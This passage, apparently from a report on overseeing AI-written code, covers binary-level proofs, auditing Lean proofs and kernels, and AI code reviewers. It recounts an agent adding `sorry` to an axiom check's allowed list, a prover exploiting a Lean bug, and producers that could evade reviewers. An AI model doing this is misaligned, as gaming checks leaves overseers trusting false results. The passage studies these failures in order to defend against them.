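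The proofs cover every input to the Lean copy of a function, but only tests connect that copy to the version people run. By the rule of three, 30,000 passes on independent random inputs would show only that the two disagree on fewer than one such input in 10,000. A bug could lie in one of those rare disagreements.

### Proofs about compiled programs

One way to avoid this gap is to prove theorems about the compiled program, the file of machine instructions that the processor carries out. This also removes the need to trust the compiler and the scripts that help build the program. In 2024, for example, an attacker who had gained the trust of the liblzma project hid malicious code in what looked like test files, and a build script added it to the finished library. A proof about the decoder's C code would have remained valid despite the attack, while a proof about the finished file would have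 had to account for the malicious code.

Machine code is much longer than source code and gives fewer clues to its purpose, so proofs about it used to be practical only for small programs. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specializes in formal methods, announced proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a file of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

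The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the bytes it receives to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a theorem about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each of the 239 entry points is that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many for fuzzing to replace the proof.

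This was a clever solution to the shortage of specifications, since developers had already written the tests and nobody had to guess what each library was for. But a theorem about crashes leaves out most of what a library should do. The theorems are stronger where the fuzz test contains its own assertion. If a test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, a proof that the assertion never fails is a substantial result about the library. The project went further in one case where, according to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard.

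OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Certain inputs could make the library write past the end of a block of memory. The affected libraries had already been fuzzed heavily, so these bugs are good evidence that proof finds faults that random inputs miss.

When Claude had to change the code to complete a proof, the theorem applies only to the repaired version and gives no assurance to people who still run the original. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes. It is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove correct, so the 239 entry points include only the successes.

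In November 2026, Google DeepMind tried to prove a harder kind of property. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how agents in the AlphaProof Code system verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. A program can avoid every crash and still send messages that an eavesdropper can read, so the specification had to cover security as well as safe use of memory. Even if the protocol's design is sound, a mistake in the code that implements it can expose messages.

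Kohli and Chaudhuri report over three million lines of Lean proof, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives about 6.5 million for the study. For a supervisor, the more useful number is the roughly 26,000 lines that the proof rests on and someone has to trust. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof on the larger count, but it is still three times the length of seL4's C code, and reading it properly would be a serious job. EconoTimes points out that the theorem covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of Signal's software library. It excludes group chats, for example, so it does not show that Signal as a whole is secure.

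### Assumptions in the theorem

A theorem about a compiled program also has to include a description of the machine that runs it. Anthropic and Theorem modelled a RISC-V processor, which is easier to model because its instruction set is small and regular. Their model has one thread of execution, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of how Linux responds to requests. They also built each program as a single file with no outside libraries. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load other libraries while the program is running. Compiling the same source code for a laptop produces a different file, to which the theorem does not apply.

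The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are working on formal verification of programs for x86 processors, which are used in most servers and many laptops. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what Zellic believes is the first published proof about a complete run of an x86 program that includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proof covers the run from when Linux loads the program to when it exits.

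Much of the difficulty comes before the programmer's own code starts. A C program begins with a function called `main`, but glibc first prepares memory and chooses the fastest version of various routines for the processor. Before `main`, a simple program runs about ten times as many different instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl, the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. One routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in musl, while the version that glibc chose for Zellic's processor has 316, including 45 jumps.

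The theorem holds under a list of conditions that Leip sets out:

- The processor is the specific model in Zellic's test machine.
- Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory.
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.
- Nobody has changed glibc's optional settings.
- A small piece of code that Linux places in every program's memory is either absent or identical to the one on the test system.

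Few readers would guess these conditions from the words "proved correct", and some of them fail in ordinary use. Linux refuses memory when a computer runs short, and a debugger can interfere with a running program. Even when the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees the specified ending only for runs that reach `main`. A run may get stuck or crash before that, though the theorem still limits what such a run can do, including what it can print.

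These conditions don't make the result less valuable, because every published theorem about a program depends on similar ones. A formal statement has to list them, whereas an ordinary test report would leave them out. Leip also argues that each further program takes less effort to verify, because people have to check the model of the processor only once. After that, they need to read only the statement about each new program, which is much shorter than the proof.

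### What a finished proof leaves out

The largest gap in a specification is usually a requirement that nobody thought to include. In one *Vero* task, the reference program was a complicated 409-line implementation of the Hungarian algorithm, a fast method for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Agents that were free to choose their own program replaced it with 164 lines that try every possible assignment and keep the cheapest. This made the proof much easier, and the answers are correct. But 20 workers and 20 jobs allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, which would take 77 years to check at a billion a second. The number of steps in the Hungarian algorithm grows only with the cube of the number of workers. The agents' program still met the specification, which required the cheapest assignment but set no time limit.

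A specification can limit the number of steps a program takes, but it rarely does. Even a step limit doesn't determine the exact running time, and small differences in running time can reveal secrets. The largest-number program does slightly more work whenever it replaces r, so it tends to take longer on a list in ascending order than on one in descending order. If the list held sealed bids, someone who could time the program precisely might learn something about their order. Attackers have recovered cryptographic keys from leaks of this kind, which engineers call side channels. The proof is still valid, because it concerns only the program's result.

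The agents' code in *The Prover Is the Judge* therefore had to pass further checks after the proof. Two tools tested whether its running time depended on secret data. Engineers had to turn this into a check with a clear pass or fail, because the verifier has no such check. The code also had to exchange messages with established programs such as OpenSSH, which was the only check of its behaviour against independent implementations. If an agent misreads a communication standard and writes both the specification and the code based on that misreading, the proof will succeed, but the program will probably fail to communicate with others. These checks can catch faults that the proof cannot, but they are weaker than proof because they cover only the cases tried.

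Hardware can also break a program that has a valid proof. Proofs about software normally assume that memory returns whatever the program stored there. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, and attackers have used this to take over computers. Processors also predict what a program will do next and start on it early. In the loop above, a processor might read L[k] before it has finished checking that k is less than |L|. It discards the result if the prediction was wrong, but the early read leaves traces that other programs can detect. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, exploit these traces. A proof that the program never reads outside the list doesn't prevent them, because such proofs usually rely on a description of the processor that leaves out these early reads.

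Finally, the description of the processor may be wrong. Suppose that in the description an instruction sets a register to zero, but the real chip leaves the register unchanged. A proof could then establish that a program is safe even though it fails on every real machine. Engineers can run instructions on the chip and compare the results with those given by the description, but this is testing, and it can miss a rare difference.

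## Auditing a machine-checked proof and its checker

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a component called the kernel checks every step of a proof and decides whether to accept it. When the kernel accepts a proof from an AI system, the supervisor still has to find out what statement the kernel accepted and whether it could have been wrong to accept it.

The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly when AI wrote the code. Does the formal statement match the claim? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? In practice, an auditor checks that the code proves the stated theorem mainly by listing the proof's axioms, and checks for kernel exploits by running an independent kernel.

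Suppose a producer has written the largest-number program in Lean and says it has proved the program correct. The theorem could begin like this:

```
theorem largest_ok (L : List Int) (h : L ≠ []) :
    largest L ∈ L ∧ ∀ n ∈ L, n ≤ largest L := by
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the proof follows it. The assumption `h` is the precondition that L is not empty. The second line is the postcondition, where `∧` means "and" and `∀` means "for every".

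### Does the statement match the claim?

The auditor reads the statement and every definition it uses. As *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference points out, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended.

The Xena Project's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write it in Lean as `∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`. But `ℕ`, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile. The mistake would become apparent when every attempt to prove the statement failed.

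As with program specifications, mistakes that make the proof easier are more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of Lean problem collections, describes theorems that are trivial because their assumptions contradict each other, such as by requiring a number to be both below and above 0. A producer could also add an assumption to `largest_ok` that no number in L exceeds `largest L`, which is half of what it had to prove.

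In an audit of Lean proofs, *ProofVMM* (2026) found that Lean can mislead readers because its operations return a default value where mathematicians would call the result undefined. For example, dividing by 0 gives 0. A theorem that a program's error rate (its errors divided by its runs) is 0 is therefore true of a program that has never been run.

A sound theorem may also prove less than its producer claims. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof does not cover. The Xena Project found that about 38 of the 290 Lean files released with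 OpenAI's October papers did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said they did. In one contribution that *ProofVMM* examined, the kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems, but none helped establish the project's intended result.

The work needed to answer this question varies enormously. A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the mistake in the Fermat statement at a glance. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's expert-checked mathematics library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the successful proof by far the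 strongest evidence that they are right. That is reasonable where a wrong definition would make the theorem false, but a successful proof does not help detect a definition that is too loose.

This question covers only the theorem's statement, not whether the Lean proof follows the written one. In *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. If they are right, the theorem that Lean checked still stands, but the Lean version gives no assurance to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse a step of it.

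### Does the code compile?

Next, the auditor rebuilds the whole project from its source files with `lake build`. Lean files can run arbitrary code during a build, so a malicious file could delete the auditor's files or tamper with the tools used in later checks. The auditor should run the build in a sandbox, on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

A failed check usually produces an error message, but sometimes the computer runs out of memory. This happened when Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until it compiled, and Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few people could check a proof of this size without similar help.

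A project can also stop compiling because Lean itself has changed. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by an AI model applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest Lean release, and only one of the site's 25 sets of checking instructions named a version of Lean. The theorems were fine, and the site repaired both files without changing any theorem's statement. A producer should supply the exact versions of Lean and the libraries it used.

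### Which axioms does the proof use?

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The three standard axioms are `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. Anyone can declare others, so a producer could declare its own theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also treats `sorry`, a placeholder for unfinished steps, as an axiom.

The auditor adds `#print axioms largest_ok` after the theorem, and Lean lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those in imported files. If the list contains `sorryAx`, some step has no proof. Any other axiom outside the standard three needs an explanation. Once the project compiles, this check takes almost no effort. An extra axiom can be legitimate if, for example, it stands for an established result that is too hard to formalise, but Rute (2025) warned on a Lean discussion forum that each extra axiom makes a proof twice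 as hard to trust.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes two ways around this check in a project where AI agents formalised a result from quantum complexity theory. First, the developers turned an unproved premise into an explicit assumption of the theorem. The list of axioms does not include such assumptions, so an auditor can find them only by reading the theorem's statement. Later, an agent whose work kept failing the automatic axiom check added `sorry` to the check's list of expected axioms. An audit caught the change after fourteen minutes, and it was the only such case recorded in the project. As with specifications, the producer should not be able to edit the list of expected axioms.

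Hostile code can also change how Lean interprets a statement, so the auditor may read one theorem while the kernel checks another. Lean's *Comparator* guards against this. The auditor writes the intended statement in a trusted file. The tool builds the producer's file in a sandbox, exports the result, and then checks outside the sandbox that the statement and its definitions match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

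Even this tool is not enough on its own when the auditor leaves part of the statement for the producer to fill in. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks for a statement S and a proof that S is equivalent to the hypothesis. The auditor expects S to be "true" or "false", but the producer can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial.

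### Does an independent kernel agree?

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. To guard against them, an auditor exports the proof and rechecks it with other kernels, preferably ones that different people wrote from scratch. Since October 2026, Lean's command `lake check --paranoid` has done this with the official kernel and four others.

If one kernel rejects a proof that another accepts, somebody has to find out why, and the reason may be harmless. In *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of whether AI models can prove conjectures about number sequences, a second check verified two proofs that the first checker had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources.

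Checking is fast for ordinary projects. One of the new kernels checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. But Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the current method will not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people now propose.

Artificial Wasteland's 26 files passed every kernel. Asking about the statement revealed more mistakes than asking any of the other three questions, and the site corrected thirteen claims that went beyond what its files proved.

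### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, Lean's official kernel and nanoda, the main independent one, both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug that let the official kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

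*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the second checker, nanoda, passed the proof because of a separate bug. The official kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda inspected that part but omitted a different check, and the proof contained an expression that got past both checkers. Nanoda's developer had already fixed its bug, but the version that passed the proof was a week old. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

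Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Independent checking also requires the system to store complete proofs, which takes a lot of memory. He compared this to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't work either when the first one breaks down. He prefers a kernel with very few rules, with features such as recursive definitions derived from those rules outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction. The proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4 work this way.

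De Moura concluded the opposite two days later. De Moura argued that independent checking still works as long as people keep both programs up to date, because the false proof needed a different bug in each. As new evidence, De Moura cited further mistakes that an OpenAI cybersecurity model had since found in the official kernel, all of which nanoda caught. Paulson had not seen cases of this kind, although these came from a deliberate search for bugs and not from a false theorem that somebody believed.

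Paulson's argument for small kernels still holds, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels. The episode also showed that a second kernel helps only if it is really independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied the design of that part.

### From accident to attack

Kernel bugs used to matter little in practice. The Collatz bug, for example, was reachable only by code that sent an unusual definition straight to the kernel, which an honest author would have no reason to write. But the rarity of such bugs doesn't protect against a producer that searches for them, just as a program's low failure rate doesn't protect against a hidden trigger number. The checkers are public, so the producer can try as many attacks as it likes in private and submit only the one that works. A kernel bug is also far more useful to it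 than a bug in a single program, because it can use one proof of a contradiction to "prove" any specification for any program.

AI models can find these bugs. On 22 July, days before the Collatz episode, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The recommended check with the comparator tool was not vulnerable to that bug. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness bugs that OpenAI had found in August by using AI to attack Lean, and that an OpenAI agent used one of them to produce two different proofs of a contradiction.

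Whether a model would do this unasked is less clear. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports not having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to prove theorems, came close by sometimes exploiting a bug in the front end of an old version of Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) found that a more guided search made this more common than plain sampling did, with 7 more false successes at a budget of 32 attempts per problem and 11 more at 128. All the false successes depended on `sorryAx`, so listing the axioms exposed them. The model may not have intended to cheat, since a search for whatever the checker accepts will also find the checker's mistakes.

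Lean's developers responded with kernels that are themselves verified. Claude wrote one called con-leche under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it never accepts a contradiction. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but a bug in the compiler or supporting code could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A single compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both. In November, when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

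The official kernel checked Con-leche's own proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. The result is also only about consistency, but that is enough for many claims about programs. One example is the claim that, on every non-empty list, the largest-number program gives the right answer within a stated number of steps. If this were false, some list would be a counterexample, and Lean could prove that by running the program on that list for that many steps. If Lean had also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent. So if Lean is consistent, any claim of this form that it proves is true.

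### The trusted base of a verified program

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. The authorities make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, and that the proof itself does not establish. For a verified largest-number program it could include all of these:

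| Item | How it could fail | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The specification and its definitions | It omits the requirement that the result be in the list | People read it and test it on examples |
| The logic and axioms | They contain a contradiction | Allowing only the standard axioms |
| The kernel, including its compiler and supporting code | It accepts an invalid proof | Several independent kernels, some of them verified |
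| The sandbox, export and comparison tools | The producer's code escapes, or the kernel checks a different statement | A separate, clean machine |
| The match between the verified program and the real one | The proof is about a copy that behaves differently | A proof about the file that people run |
| The compiler and linker | They turn correct source code into wrong instructions | A verified compiler, or a proof about the compiled file |
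| Libraries and the runtime, the code that supports a running program | They corrupt memory | Including them in the proof |
| The description of the processor and operating system | An instruction behaves differently on the real chip | Tests on real chips |
| The hardware | A bit flips in memory | Error-correcting memory |
| The conditions of use | Somebody runs the program on an empty list | Checking the precondition at run time |

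Lean's logic is probably the safest item to trust. Earlier work showed that it is consistent if and only if standard set theory stays consistent when extended with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean and this extended set theory can prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who trusts the extended set theory therefore has no separate reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements.

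The other items depend heavily on how engineers do the proof. *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for verifying cryptographic proof systems, warns that two verified products can rest on very different assumptions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel, down to its compiled file. Besides the theorem, the stated base consists of a description of the RISC-V processor, a tool that translates that description for Rocq, Rocq's own kernel, and a Python script that copies the compiled file into Rocq. The base excludes the C code, the compiler and the linker because the proof is about the compiled file. The work also exposed a bug in the processor description. By contrast, the proofs about Rust code in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* rely on the Rust compiler and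 on descriptions of special processor instructions that people copied from the manufacturers' manuals.

A reader often has to judge whether the verified program matches the real one. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks AI models to fix faults in real software and prove the fixes correct, gives this job to a hostile auditor. The auditor compares the two programs step by step, looking for a difference that would let the real one misbehave. Another auditor tries to write a program that is plainly wrong but still meets the specification.

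Faults occur in the trusted base. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* described tests of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The tests found two bugs, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One was in a part that had no specification, and let an attacker make the program unavailable. The other was in Lean's runtime, which other compiled Lean programs also use, and could cause the program to write past the end of a block of memory.

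## Code review by AI models

Both bugs in lean-zip were in code that no theorem covered, and most software has no theorems proved about it. An AI reviewer can still examine such code because it doesn't need a formal specification. It infers what the author wanted from evidence such as the original request and the surrounding code.

A reviewer can also question the author's intent, which a proof assumes is correct. For example, a reviewer that has seen the code for the weather station's thermometer could ask whether 999 should count as a temperature. But a reviewer's approval is only a judgement, and it gives little assurance until somebody has measured how often the reviewer is wrong.

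### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early attempt by OpenAI to train a model from the GPT-4 family to review code. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, but the raters were missing errors in its code. CriticGPT read a question and an answer, quoted the doubtful lines and explained what was wrong with them.

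Training a critic requires knowing which bugs it should have found, but nobody has a complete list of the bugs in an ordinary program, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs. In one example, a function was meant to return n separate empty lists. The contractor changed the code to `[[]] * n`, which in Python gives n references to a single list, so adding an item to one adds it to all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs subtle, contractors also had to check that an existing AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

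CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They tended to write shorter reviews than the models, and some didn't know the libraries involved.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 63% of comparisons on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. One such error was in a function that should have opened files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, so it would also have opened files in a folder called `/safedir2`. CriticGPT pointed out this flaw.

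CriticGPT also invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. The programs were short, and CriticGPT could not see other files. Planted bugs also differ from the mistakes that models make naturally, so results on them are a rough guide to how CriticGPT would do in ordinary use.

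### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

The code reviewer that OpenAI described in December 2025 works on whole projects. Trębacz and colleagues wanted it to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost, which they express as a quantity to maximise:

```
P(correct) × cost saved
  − cost of human checking
  − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being right, checking it takes an hour, and the bug would take ten hours to deal with later. A false alarm wastes another hour, perhaps because somebody changes code that was correct. On average, the comment then saves (0.5 × 10) − 1 − (0.5 × 1) = 3.5 hours. Pointing out a typo in someone's private notes can have negative value even if the comment is certainly right, because reading it takes more time than the error would ever waste.

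With the same hours counted for checking and for false alarms, a comment about a bug that would waste ten hours is worth making if its chance of being right exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. For a bug that would waste 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to 0.2%. A supervisor who fears sabotage should therefore want to hear much weaker suspicions than a developer who wants to finish a feature. Developers can partly adjust for this in OpenAI's reviewer by telling it how much to report for each project or part of a project.

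Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. It caught more critical faults with fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code, and training it specifically for review helped further. For example, if a change adds a call to the largest-number program, the changed lines don't show that the thermometer records 999 when it fails. A reviewer with the whole repository can find that out, and one that can also run code can simulate a failed thermometer and check what the program returns.

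The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. These are only rough measures of precision, the share of a checker's reports that are real faults, because people may accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument or wrongly ignore a good one. The lower figure for AI-written code could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms there, or that people take less care over code they didn't write. Neither figure measures recall, the share of real faults that the reviewer finds. However, Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes later needed bug fixes, which suggests that the reviewer was stopping some real faults.

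A separate experiment measured recall on faults that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. It varied how much reasoning the newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could do. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious faults. But as its reasoning was reduced, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

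Trębacz and colleagues suggest only that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. A plausible reason is that a coding agent tests its work and fixes obvious mistakes before submitting it, so the remaining faults take more reasoning to find. The reviewer and the producer also used the same underlying model, so a quick review may have repeated the producer's assumptions. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Its recall figures are probably too high, because the test set contained no faults that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed.

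### What a reviewer's error rates mean for accepted code

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 changes and 50 of them have a serious fault. A reviewer flags 40 of the faulty changes (80%) and 95 of the 950 sound ones (10%). If the supervisor accepts everything else, 10 of the 865 accepted changes (1.2%) are faulty, compared with 5% without review. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

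| Recall | Sound changes flagged | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision | Faults among accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| 40% | 10% | 20 | 95 | 17% | 30 of 885 (3.4%) |
| 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 61% | 20 of 951 (2.1%) |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 95 | 5% | 45 of 900 (5.0%) |

Halving recall from 80% to 40% triples the number of missed faults, but developers see the same number of false alarms and may not notice the difference. They would probably prefer the reviewer with 61% precision, because most of its reports are right, even though it misses twice as many faults as the one with 80% recall. The reviewer with 10% recall flags faulty changes no more often than sound ones, so its approval gives the supervisor no information about whether a change is sound. A hostile producer that learned which faults a reviewer overlooks could push even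 a good reviewer towards that level of performance.

False alarms also take time. If each flagged change took an hour to investigate, as one comment did for Trębacz, the reviewer with 80% recall would create 135 hours of work, 95 of them spent on correct code. Precision also falls as the producer improves. If 5 of the 1,000 changes were faulty, the same reviewer would catch 4 and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 4% of its reports would be right, and developers would be more tempted to ignore them.

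Measured recall varies widely with the task. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested four models on short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with planted errors. A typical single review found between 20% and 40% of the errors. In Anthropic's logic-bug study, code review found nearly twice as many bugs when the researchers told the model which rule the code might break. A recall of 80% is therefore optimistic for difficult faults unless the reviewer knows what the code is supposed to do.

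### Shared blind spots

A second review raises recall only if the second reviewer notices problems that the first one missed. A model that reviews its own code may overlook the same cases again, as programmers do when they test their own work.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that had received an AI review. In 208,145 of them, or 84%, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. The reviewing model may still have differed from the one that wrote the code, since a product can use several models.

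Song's experiment gives some idea of how much it helps to have a different model do the second review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work and planted five errors in each. One review by the same model in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by Opus raised the total to 64, while a second review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised it to 85. If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found about 96, so the models tended to miss some of the same errors even though they came from different companies.

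The gain may not have come from using a different model, because GPT-5.4 also found more errors by itself. Of the 145 errors that Song could compare, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. On programs alone, Claude's reviews of its own work had the best balance of precision and recall. An unaudited program determined which errors each review had found, so small differences mean little. Claude planted the errors deliberately, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that come from a model's own misunderstanding, where shared blind spots should matter most.

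Models also review their own code less accurately in the conversation where they wrote it than in a fresh one. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code they had just written. In a fresh conversation, the models rated working code above faulty code about 99% of the time. In the original conversation, this fell to between 89% and 92%, mainly because they rated their faulty code too highly. In another test, hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, and it was five times as likely to approve that code in the original conversation as in a fresh one.

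Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, and extra reasoning did not reliably help. The bias was much weaker for code from other sources, so a developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code may overrate how well it will check its own code. Starting a new conversation is an easy remedy, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

Models may also misjudge quality when they compare their work with someone else's. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that such a preference is not always a bias, since a strong model's own answer may really be better. That cannot explain Epoch's result, because the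 human work was better.

Models also often appear to favour their own output over that of other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. The preference is therefore not always a bias.

For code, much of the apparent self-preference seems to come from style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. When only one solution came with a written description of what it did, Claude picked that one in 84% of cases. Once the code had a uniform style, no model showed a significant preference for its own. A producer could easily exploit this preference for style by adding a neat description to the version that starts from 0, making it more attractive to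 such a reviewer without fixing the bug.

Using a different model as the reviewer may not remove the bias either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models prefer text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If this also holds for code, a model from another company could still undervalue code written by a human.

A model could also learn to write code that its reviewer will not question. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this. They track whether the reviewer finds useful problems about as often in Codex's changes as in human ones, and so far it has. This suggests that the reviewer still catches ordinary faults, but if code were written to evade the reviewer and succeeded, there would be no comment to count.

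### Relying on a clean review

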